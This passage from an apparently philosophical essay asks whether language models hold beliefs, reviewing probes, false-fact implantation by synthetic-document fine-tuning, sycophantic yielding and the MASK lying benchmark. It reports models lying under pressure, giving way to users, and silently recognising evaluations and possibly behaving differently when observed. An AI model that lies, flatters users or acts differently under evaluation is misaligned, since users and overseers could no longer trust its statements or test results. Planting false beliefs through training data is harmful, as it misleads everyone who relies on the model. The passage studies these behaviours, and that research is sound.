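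Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of how intervening on a belief should affect a model. The model must advise someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. The researchers then alter its activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief, because the representation helped it choose a means to an end.

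Most actual experiments have been simpler. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, and changed their answers by altering what seemed to be the internal representation of truth. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it shows only that the models use the representation to classify statements. In the umbrella test, the same representation must also affect advice. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that nobody has comprehensive tests of this sort. One difficulty is that honest and deceptive models would both do better with true beliefs, but would use them to write quite different things.

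Failed interventions can also mislead. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off individual neurons, the simple units of a network, to see what each contributed to the output. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. So if researchers alter one component and the answer stays the same, the model may still have been using that component along with others. The neurons involved in a fact generally represented related concepts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helped to produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of when this neuron is active did not mention "John", so researchers who looked only at correlations could easily have missed what it did.

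### Looking inside or watching behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think internal methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes. Probes find what researchers train them to find. In the Othello experiments, the results depended heavily on whether the researchers described the board in terms of black and white or whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth could instead detect what experts believe, if the two coincide in the examples.

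Their main argument concerns the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan her case around it, without believing it. What she accepts will guide what she says, fit together with other things she accepts, and cover many subjects, so it could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require. We can tell the two apart only by seeing how she behaves in different situations. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, whereas the lawyer may drop her assumption as soon as she gets home. Norby's gold tooth, which guides a conversation for a few minutes, is similar. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can draw this distinction. They also doubt that probes could discover beliefs as fragmented as Jack's, since that requires observing a system under many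 elicitation conditions.

They support this with a comparison from neuroscience. Some weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and biologists studied their responses by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, scientists realised that prey produce much narrower signals, so they tested those and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with what models do in the same way, varying their training, prompts, tools and how much of a conversation they can see. They would keep the internal methods but give them a smaller role.

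Representationalists reply that a language model's behaviour is poor evidence of its beliefs. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, one can offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want one. But researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model, which they can't do with a person. Goldstein and Levinstein call this "perfect internal access".

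This reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein could say that models did no long-term planning. Agents with tools now work towards goals over many steps, which gives us much more behaviour to interpret. Also, someone with perfect access to a model's numbers may still not know what they mean.

Representationalists have a stronger case when it comes to deception. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. It might base its recommendations partly on race but justify each one by citing experience. A large enough study of its decisions could reveal the bias, but no single interview would. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would be even harder to catch by observing its behaviour, and Friedman and Duede themselves raise the possibility that models could act differently when they detect that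 they are being observed.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because an intervention is partly a behavioural test. Researchers could also use probes to look for the difference between belief and acceptance, by having a model defend a client whom the evidence shows to be guilty. If the internal marker for "the client is innocent" stayed at false throughout the defence speech, the model would seem to accept the client's innocence without believing it. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for such a test would be a research project in itself. That is a reason to do the project, which would need both behavioural evidence and evidence from probes.

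### Turning activity into words

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require researchers to choose what to look for in advance. One copy of the model learns to turn internal activity into a written description. A second copy is given only the description and learns to reconstruct the activity from it. The better the reconstruction, the more of the original information the description must have contained.

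Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to look for problems and found cases in which Claude, in their words, "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post on the work, reports that the descriptions mentioned an evaluation on 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark.

The training rewards a description only for helping the second copy, which doesn't guarantee that it is true. The same post warns that descriptions can contain false claims and can change with the network layer they come from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases in other ways, for example by varying the prompt. Another technique reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that an improved version found the intermediate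 steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as preliminary work.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools have become more important because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to explain neural networks completely. That has proved difficult, but translating their activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main line of defence. That level of trust seems right for philosophers too. A description that mentions an evaluation is a good reason to investigate whether the model believes it is in one,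 but does not establish that it does.

### From grammar to belief

A language model has something much like a speaker's grammar. After the word "People" it is likely to predict "are", and if researchers change its representation of the word from plural to singular, it should predict "is" instead. The model uses this information constantly, but for little except choosing words. It can also explain that verbs agree with their subjects, because its training included grammar books. That explanation need not draw on the state that selects the verb, any more than a linguist's theory draws on the state that governs her own speech. The Othello network's information about the board is similarly limited, since the network can use it only to choose moves, just as the rat in Evans's example can use its information only to avoid the food.

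Gemma's information about the Volvo B58 seems even less like a belief. A speaker's grammar at least shapes what she says, but Gemma kept answering "BMW". If the model could say where the maker was based, or which other vehicles the company produced, its information would be more like Jack's, and we would have some reason to say that it believed Volvo made the bus. Until someone shows that it can, "hidden information" is a safer description than "hidden knowledge".

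The unspoken awareness of being evaluated is the best candidate for a belief, if the descriptions are right. The model's silence about it need not count against this, since the Muscovite who condemned the purges also kept quiet. Whether it is a belief depends on how many things the model uses it for. If it leads the model to guess how the test is scored, take more care over rules, and assume that an email it sends will reach nobody, then it combines with other information and serves many purposes, as a belief should. If it only makes the model's prose slightly more formal, it is more like the enlarged pupils in Hess's photograph, which affected what the men thought without their drawing any conclusion from them.

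## False facts implanted by training

A model can use information in many tasks without accepting it as true, just as the defence lawyer can argue from her client's innocence without believing in it. Researchers can test for acceptance by training a model on a false claim and then trying to persuade it that the claim is false. Interpreting the results requires an account of what accepting a claim involves.

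### Two kinds of endorsement

Immediate endorsement is automatic, like Otto's acceptance of his notebook entries. Considered endorsement means still accepting the information after checking it, for example by comparing it with other things one knows or trying to answer an objection.

Suppose a woman who moved house last month gives a shop assistant her old postcode. When he asks if she is sure, she corrects herself at once. She endorsed the old postcode when she first answered, but not after a moment's thought. It would be odd to say she believed she still lived at the old address, because she had known for weeks that she had moved.

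Someone can fail a check on a belief they held until then. Suppose a man in London has always thought that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. When asked to think about it, he realises that this can't be right, because Australia has winter in July. He no longer believes it, but he did before. Unlike the woman, who recalled an answer she had already accepted, he reached a new conclusion.

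Belief therefore seems to require immediate endorsement but not considered endorsement. A failed check counts against belief mainly when it reveals a contrary answer the system already had. Some philosophers would require more, such as Zed Adams and Maher, who think a system must be capable of a kind of self-criticism. But young children believe many things they couldn't check, and adults never check most of what they believe. Considered endorsement is still useful evidence, because a check often exposes slips and pretences.

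### Three ways to implant a fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Five were claims about events after the model's training data ended, such as that the Assad regime in Syria crushed the uprising of December 2024. Another five were about earlier events, such as that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, when they voted to keep them. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other nine were "egregious", meaning that they contradict basic knowledge, such as that some honeybees break the sound barrier or that the Berlin Wall was a hoax by Western intelligence.

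For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and some of its consequences. They then compared three ways of getting the fact into the model:

- Prompting: another model wrote 20 instructions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- Direct editing of the weights: a method called AlphaEdit finds where the model stores an association, such as the one between cakes and an oven temperature, and changes the weights there. It descends from the work that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.
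- Training on synthetic documents: another model wrote 40,000 news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other texts that supported the false fact. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measure generality, which is whether the model uses the fact when a task involves it only indirectly, and robustness, which is whether the model keeps to the fact when someone challenges it or asks it to check. They also use probes to test whether the model's internal activity represents the fact as it represents known truths.

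Direct editing did badly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others, as the Eiffel Tower edit had done.

Prompting did well on generality, except with egregious facts, but the prompted model often abandoned the implanted fact when challenged. In one test, both models received an instruction saying that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model correctly said that the Kansas amendment had failed, while the model trained on documents said that it had passed by 52 per cent to 48. In another test, a second model argued against the implanted fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave in, but the trained one usually defended its claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

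Training on documents was the only method that did well on all three measures, and its success depended on the grade of the fact:

| Grade of fact | Number of facts | Used in indirect tasks | Kept when challenged | Strictest probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ended | 5 | Usually | Usually | Could not tell them from truths |
| Earlier events | 5 | Usually | Usually | Missed three of the five |
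| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Usually | Usually | Detected them |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Less often | Often not | Detected them |

The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted much of this variation, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction). Variety in the documents also mattered. When the researchers instead used 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. In an access table, the rows for direct questions would be filled and many of the others empty.

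Two kinds of probe gave different results. An ordinary probe, trained on statements unrelated to the implanted facts, classified most of those facts as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt. This is a problem for using such a probe to detect belief, because the model soon stopped asserting the prompted facts when challenged. The probe may be detecting something closer to immediate endorsement.

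The stricter probe detected more of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and included 20 more facts that they did not implant. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. The false facts it detected may still be beliefs, because the training documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have used this difference.

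To test whether the trained model was only playing along, Slocum and colleagues compared it with a model that they had told to pretend the false fact was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions but gave up the claim much more readily when told to scrutinise its answers. In invented situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model largely dropped the subtle falsehoods and the false events from before the cutoff, while the trained model kept to them. This is close to the test that distinguishes the defence lawyer's assumption from a belief, and the trained model's behaviour fits a belief better than an assumption.

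Some experiments of this kind find narrower effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the models' attitudes in answers to direct questions about these topics, but not their behaviour in practical tasks. The difference may be due to the content. A false belief about oven temperatures can easily show up in a recipe, which needs a temperature, whereas a disapproving attitude to the gig economy has a clear bearing on few tasks.

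### Cakes and gravity

One of the egregious facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C). The trained model used the false temperature when it wrote a program for a smart oven and a web page with a recipe. It also relied on it to answer questions that didn't mention it, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery should have. Slocum and colleagues also asked for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

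To test whether more reasoning would undo the training, the researchers implanted the same false fact in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers. In one case, the model noted that 350°F is the common advice, weighed the two temperatures over nearly 1,000 tokens, and chose 450°F. Across six implanted facts, extra reasoning made almost no difference, and models reversed their position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases.

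This looks like considered endorsement, because the model thought of the right answer and rejected it. But the model's scrutiny is good evidence of endorsement only if it could have led the model to give up the implanted fact. When the researchers pointed out that an implanted fact conflicted with other things known about the world, models often replied that the matter needed "a nuanced understanding" and kept defending the fact. People also rationalise, and we don't conclude that they lack the belief, but rationalising does make a belief's survival under scrutiny weaker evidence of endorsement than it seems. The reasoning was also short by current standards, at no more than about 1,200 tokens, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that training in reasoning has not taught models to question what they are sure of.

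The implanted fact about gravity was less stable. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The documents claimed that Newton had discovered an inverse-cube law instead:

F = Gm₁m₂/r³

Doubling the distance between two planets cuts the force between them to a quarter under the true law of gravity, and to an eighth under the false inverse-cube law. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the training also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it what was wrong with a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it identified the law as false.

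The request implied that something in the text was false, but the Kansas case suggests that this hint is not enough to make a model reject an implanted fact. The researchers told the model trained on the false Kansas claim that a text about the vote reflected another model's false beliefs, and asked it to find the error. The model made a muddled complaint about when an abortion ban had taken effect, and repeated that the amendment had passed.

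The gravity model resembles the woman who gave her old postcode. It almost certainly didn't have to work out that the inverse-cube law is false, because its original training must have included the correct law many times, and the request for a critique led it to recall that law. By the standard above, this counts against saying that it believed in the inverse-cube law. But the woman will probably get her postcode right next time, whereas the model will go back to solving problems with the wrong law in a new conversation, because criticising a text doesn't change its weights. Since it uses one law to solve problems and the other to criticise texts, it doesn't clearly believe either.

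The cake model is a better candidate for having a belief, but it is not a perfect one either. When Slocum and colleagues gave models two full accounts, one true and one false, and asked which was more likely, the egregious facts did badly as a group. The Kansas result is a safer example because the model used it, defended it in debate and kept to it when told to look for mistakes.

### Beliefs put there from outside

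No model decided to accept the Kansas result, which matters for the condition that Clark and Chalmers were least sure about, that the believer must have consciously endorsed the information in the past. Suppose someone forges an entry in Otto's notebook that puts the museum on 51st Street. Otto never accepted this, but he will trust it as soon as he reads it. The forged address is already one of his standing beliefs if only his present relation to the entry matters, but if it also matters how the entry got there, he acquires the belief only when he reads it.

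The synthetic documents are a more thorough forgery. When asked, the original Llama model rated many of them as highly artificial, but training on them still changed what it said. Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document saying the document was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the effect of training for the egregious facts and made little or no difference for the others. The model could recognise the notice when asked about it, but either it didn't use this ability during training or using it made no difference.

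The false facts did not take hold when the researchers rewrote the training material as conversations, with an instruction saying that the facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. Once the instruction was removed, the model no longer stated them. So training does not implant everything that a model reads or writes. It matters whether the model learns a claim as something to assert or as part of a performance. Learning a claim as something to assert is a rough substitute for having endorsed it in the past, but a poor one, because nothing in the process requires the model to consider whether the claim is true.

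Language models learn nearly everything without consciously endorsing it. Training put "Paris is the capital of France" into the weights much as it did the Kansas result. If belief requires past conscious endorsement, models probably have no standing beliefs, true or false. But people also absorb a great deal in childhood without ever deciding to accept it, and no one doubts that they believe it, which is a good reason to drop the condition. Denying that an implanted fact is really the model's own belief then requires a different argument, such as that the fact fits poorly with the rest of what the model has learned. That argument has some force for the implanted claim about gravity but very little for the one about Kansas.

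Otto would start checking his notebook if he learned that someone had been writing in it. The trained models mostly didn't respond that way when told that they had learned something false, perhaps because they couldn't tell the implanted facts from their other beliefs. When asked directly what the false information might be, models trained by the final method could hardly ever say. But when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, they often named the implanted fact, apparently because the training documents had so often presented it as surprising. The models didn't use this clue to correct themselves.

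Implanted false facts can also be too accessible. In an early version of the training, which left out the ordinary web pages, a model that had learned a false story about a drug for motor neurone disease mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. A person who brought up the same drug in every conversation would seem to have an obsession more than a belief. Adding the web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special tag greatly reduced these irrelevant mentions.

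### Giving way to a user

The model that defended a false result in Kansas for four turns seems much more stubborn than the models in another set of experiments. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established truths: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Every model gave way at some point.

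Sharma and colleagues (2023), cited by Sokol and colleagues, found that models often side with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is true, probably because the people who rated answers during training preferred agreeable ones. Researchers have since built tests to measure this tendency, including SyconBench and TruthDecay, both from 2025.

Sokol and colleagues looked more specifically at whether language models protect core beliefs from counterarguments the way people do. A core belief, as they use the term, is one on which many other beliefs depend. A person may be certain that they had toast for breakfast, but almost nothing else they believe depends on it. Counting, measurement and everything based on them depend on 2 + 2 being 4. Wittgenstein thought that some certainties, such as that one has hands, are so basic that they help determine what counts as evidence, and so are not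 normally open to doubt. When people can't answer an argument against such a belief, they usually keep the belief and assume the argument is flawed.

Each conversation began with a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The user then pressured the model without offering any evidence for the statement. In some messages the user appealed to friendship and trust. In others the user claimed that the model had merely absorbed its training data and could not know whether any of it was true. The user also used the model's concessions against it and criticised its habits of argument, such as always finding a graceful way to avoid committing itself. A model counted as giving way if it accepted the false statement or openly suspended judgment, but not if it only admitted that it was not certain.

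The eight models tested in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, typically gave in within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to persuade them. A DeepSeek model said that the Earth is flat after being asked to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data. Several of the eight models tested in February 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted this kind of pressure and gave in only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything at all.

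These results show that the models can give way, but not how often they do, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any run. They also didn't try the same messages on people or on less important facts, so the study can't show that models give up 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as a piece of trivia. More capable models have since replaced those in the study.

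The Kansas model probably behaved differently because its opponent argued about the vote, and the model had plenty of invented detail to reply with. The user in Sokol and colleagues' study attacked the model's right to be sure of anything. They observed that models held out while they had a rebuttal and gave way when they ran out. A first-year philosophy student may also fail to refute the argument that she could be dreaming, but she still believes she is in a lecture room.

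### Never endorsed, or endorsed and then yielded

The models in these conversations may never have endorsed the claims. They may have produced "the Earth is round" because it was the likeliest reply, and "the Earth is flat" when that became likelier. Alternatively, a model may have endorsed the first answer and then given in to social pressure, like an employee who agrees with her boss that a meeting is on Tuesday while still believing it is on Wednesday.

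The first reading is too strong. Before the pressure began, the models firmly rejected the false statements and gave good reasons. Their use of arithmetic and geography in many other tasks is also hard to explain if they endorse nothing. In a new conversation, the same model will say that the Earth is round, so whatever standing belief it had is still there.

Many of the replies also look like the model giving in to the user. When GPT-4o announced its conversion, it invited the user to "walk together on this shared ground" and then described stars hanging from a dome like lanterns, which reads like fiction. The user had asked for sincere agreement, and the researchers excluded replies that the model presented as hypothetical, but they accept that a model might play along without saying so.

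The sceptical arguments are a further reason to think that some models were yielding. If a model can't trust anything it learned from data, it should suspend judgment about the Earth's shape, not conclude that the Earth is flat. A model that suspends judgment may therefore have been persuaded, but one that asserts the false statement is claiming something the argument doesn't support. Sokol and colleagues counted both outcomes together, so their results don't show which was more common.

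A third possibility is that the model really changes its mind, but only for the length of the conversation. This makes sense if, as Chalmers holds, the believer is an entity bound to a particular conversation. That entity could start out believing that the Earth is round and end up believing that it is flat, while the entity in the next conversation starts afresh. Telling such a change of belief from yielding requires finding out what the model would say without the pressure.

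Neither result is strong evidence against belief by the standard used for gravity. An appeal to friendship is not a check, because it gives the model no reason to think the claim is false. Giving in to it doesn't show a lack of considered endorsement, although it does show that what a model says is a poor guide to what it believes. The argument about training data is closer to a real check, but it applies equally to everything the model has learned. Giving in to that argument doesn't show that the model never believed the claim, just as someone who briefly loses confidence in all her beliefs in a seminar hasn't shown that she never had any.

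### Separating what a model says from what it believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to elicit what a model says when it is not under pressure. The paper defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and is made to get someone to accept it as true. Detecting lies therefore required measuring statements and beliefs separately.

The test has 1,500 cases, each about a fact that can be looked up, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 (11.4 per cent). The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass. Separately, it answers three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no. A second model identifies which answer each reply commits the first model to.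 If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and otherwise the model counts as having none.

If a model's neutral answers correctly put the poverty rate above 5 per cent but its press statement puts it below, the model believes the truth and is lying. A model that puts the rate below 5 per cent in both places is mistaken but honest. Ren and colleagues wanted to separate these cases because earlier tests of honesty had mostly measured how much a model knew. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest.

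Of the ten models with listed rates, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that models under pressure often contradict what they consistently say otherwise. When asked, the models also tended to report that they had lied.

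Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claimed new evidence, because these might reasonably persuade the model and so change its beliefs by accident. The intention to deceive is harder to establish. They built it into the situations without testing for it, so a model that thought it was writing fiction on request would count as lying.

Developers also train models to give helpful answers in neutral conversations, so the neutral answers may be no more sincere than the pressured ones. MASK may then only be comparing two rows of an access table and labeling one of them belief. One reason to prefer the neutral row is that it should predict much better what the model will do outside the pressured situation, just as the employee's diary predicts when she will turn up for the meeting.

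MASK's weakness is that it tests only for immediate endorsement. If asked neutral questions about how force changes with distance, the gravity model would probably give the inverse-cube law each time, and MASK would record this as the model's belief. If asked to critique a text, the model would have given the other answer. Slocum and colleagues' tests are therefore more demanding, though they also take far more resources to run.

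A similar comparison could help settle what happened in Sokol and colleagues' conversations. After a model had agreed that the Earth is flat, the user could ask it, in the same conversation, for the time in Tokyo when it is noon in London, or for the shortest flight path from Santiago to Sydney. If it answered as usual, it had only given in to the user. If it said that the question no longer made sense, or drew a route on a flat disc, it might have changed its mind or might be playing a role very consistently. Sokol and colleagues suggest also using probes to see whether the model's representation of the claim changes when it gives in.

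## One degree of belief behind many decisions

A belief should guide many different decisions. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella, moves the picnic indoors and turns down a bet that the afternoon will be dry. If she takes the umbrella but bets heavily that it will stay dry, it is hard to say what she expects. Asking a model for the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney is therefore a better test of whether it believes the Earth is flat than asking again about the Earth's shape.

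Beliefs of this kind come in degrees, and how strong a belief must be before a person acts on it depends on the stakes. Someone who believes there is a 30 per cent chance of rain can consistently carry an umbrella without postponing a wedding. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) bases a test on this idea. If a model has a belief about some question, a single number representing its degree of belief should predict how it responds to many differently worded tasks that depend on that question.

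### Sixteen outputs for each case

The cases came from three subjects. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, with details such as age and weight, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

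Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each subject and asked nine models for 16 outputs on every case, telling them to reason first. Three outputs were reports of how likely the event was: a number between 0 and 1, a point on a five-point scale, and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve used four thresholds for acting, from 5 to 33.3 per cent, and described each in three ways. For a threshold of 20 per cent, the model had to:

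- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing the disease costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient;
- accept or decline a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Someone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three when the chance of disease is above 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent the bet breaks even, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1.

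### From a degree of belief to a decision

Smolin and Wilder call the degree of belief z. Each yes-or-no task has its own rule for turning z into the probability that the model says yes (a = 1):

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 0.6 has odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so its logit is about 0.405. The number β determines how sharply the model switches from no to yes as z rises, and α helps determine where it switches.

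Suppose that α = 1, β = 2 and z = 0.6. The right-hand side is 1 + 2 × 0.405, or about 1.81, which is the logit of 0.86, so the model answers yes about 86 per cent of the time. It is equally likely to answer yes or no when the right-hand side is zero, where logit(z) is −0.5 and z is about 0.38. At z = 0.3 it answers yes a third of the time. A model that followed the 20 per cent instruction exactly would switch from no to yes at z = 0.2, and its β would be very large.

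The rule has to be this restrictive because one number can encode any behaviour if researchers may decode it however they like. Suppose a model answered the 13 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Someone could write its answers as ones and zeros after a decimal point, such as 0.1011001110100, and make the rule for the fifth question "read the fifth digit". The number would reproduce every answer without being a degree of belief in anything. Smolin and Wilder therefore require β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely, and they require the model's reported probability to equal z on average. Their predictions hardly changed when they allowed more flexible curves, or two hidden numbers instead of one.

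They also tested the rules on new cases. For each case, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

### How well one number predicts

They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases with different actual responses that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses. Scores were much lower for less capable models. These models were more likely to say yes when z was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

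The predictions also transferred to new descriptions and subjects. Smolin and Wilder fitted a single rule to decisions under two of the three descriptions and used it to predict decisions under the third, then did the same across the three subjects. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the description and the subject were new, so someone who had seen such a model bet on werewolves could predict which patients it would screen. For weaker models, accuracy fell significantly.

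A model can also be asked directly for a probability. For the best models, that one answer had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of the 15 other responses combined. For weak models it had much less. Weak models were also more sensitive to the description, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. This doesn't show that they had no degree of belief, since a cautious person might also avoid bets. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. The strongest model they examined, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed almost none of these effects.

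### When stated probabilities and decisions come apart

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, reached a less favourable result. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or abstain. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient, the decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. But if a model gives a hundred patients a 30 per cent chance each, and the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions draw on information that is missing from its stated probabilities.

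The researchers found that the models' decisions contained some information about illness beyond their stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced prediction error by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, but by 5 or 6 per cent on average for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The researchers also tested whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, without assuming anything about the model's preferences. Only one combination, Llama on childhood fever, clearly failed this test.

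These results can both be true, because a number can predict very well and still leave something out. Yamin and colleagues asked whether one stated number leaves anything out, while Smolin and Wilder asked how much a number inferred from many responses can predict. Smolin and Wilder found little leftover information about the true outcome for capable models, but they used all 16 responses, and a single report is noisier. A doctor who assesses the same patient on two days may notice different things, so her decision on Tuesday can add information to the probability she gave on Monday, even if she was honest both times. Separate conversations with a model could differ in the same way.

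Small models have a more basic problem. Their decisions often conflict with the probabilities they state in the same response. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with at most 12 billion weights. In one task, the penalty was 100 for giving a student unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then dropped out. Support is therefore worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent, so withholding it is inconsistent with a stated probability of 40 per cent. When the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions were inconsistent in this way. When the prompt mentioned payoffs, their stated probabilities also shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the payoffs were no evidence about the student.

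Reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5 and 8 per cent for three of the six models. Smolin and Wilder's prompts always asked for reasoning, and their best models were far more capable, which probably explains much of the difference in results. The researchers also trained each model to keep its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. Errors fell even in subjects the training had not covered, but the models still had difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of payoff description. Since the training never supplied better probabilities, part of what the models had lacked was skill in applying their beliefs. Similarly, a person who believes that it will rain may have trouble betting on it because they are bad at working out odds.

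### The evidence behind a belief

Two people can think a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, one after two tosses and the other after forty. They will accept the same bets today, but another toss should change the first person's estimate more. If they started with no view about the coin, their probability of heads after seeing k heads in n tosses should be (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the next toss is heads, the first person should move from 50 to 60 per cent and the second only to about 51 per cent.

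Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure the weight, they gave models some evidence about a coin, added m new tosses, and estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the old evidence (a) and on the new (S):

w = m × a/S

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64, the number of tosses already seen. The models saw the 64 tosses either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, but across nine open-weight models w ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

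In the smaller models, even the content depended on how the researchers asked. Showing Llama 3.1 8B a record of coin tosses strongly affected how it continued the sequence but had almost no effect on the estimate it stated. Telling it the rate of heads changed the stated estimate much more than the continuation, so no single degree of belief could predict both responses.

Most of the conflict with Smolin and Wilder again comes from differences in study design. Smolin and Wilder gave the model the same evidence each time and never added more, so their test measures content, not weight. They also let the models reason, whereas Li and colleagues mostly did not. When three of the open-weight models reasoned first, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses, and they then gave 64 observations in either form the weight of between 58 and 67. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep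 an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the weight by rereading the text. If so, an agent that replaces a long record with a short note may keep the same belief for now but later revise it quite differently than it would have with the full record. Responding properly to evidence is part of the role of a belief, so a model could do very well on Smolin and Wilder's test and still lack part of that role.

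### Stable dispositions to act

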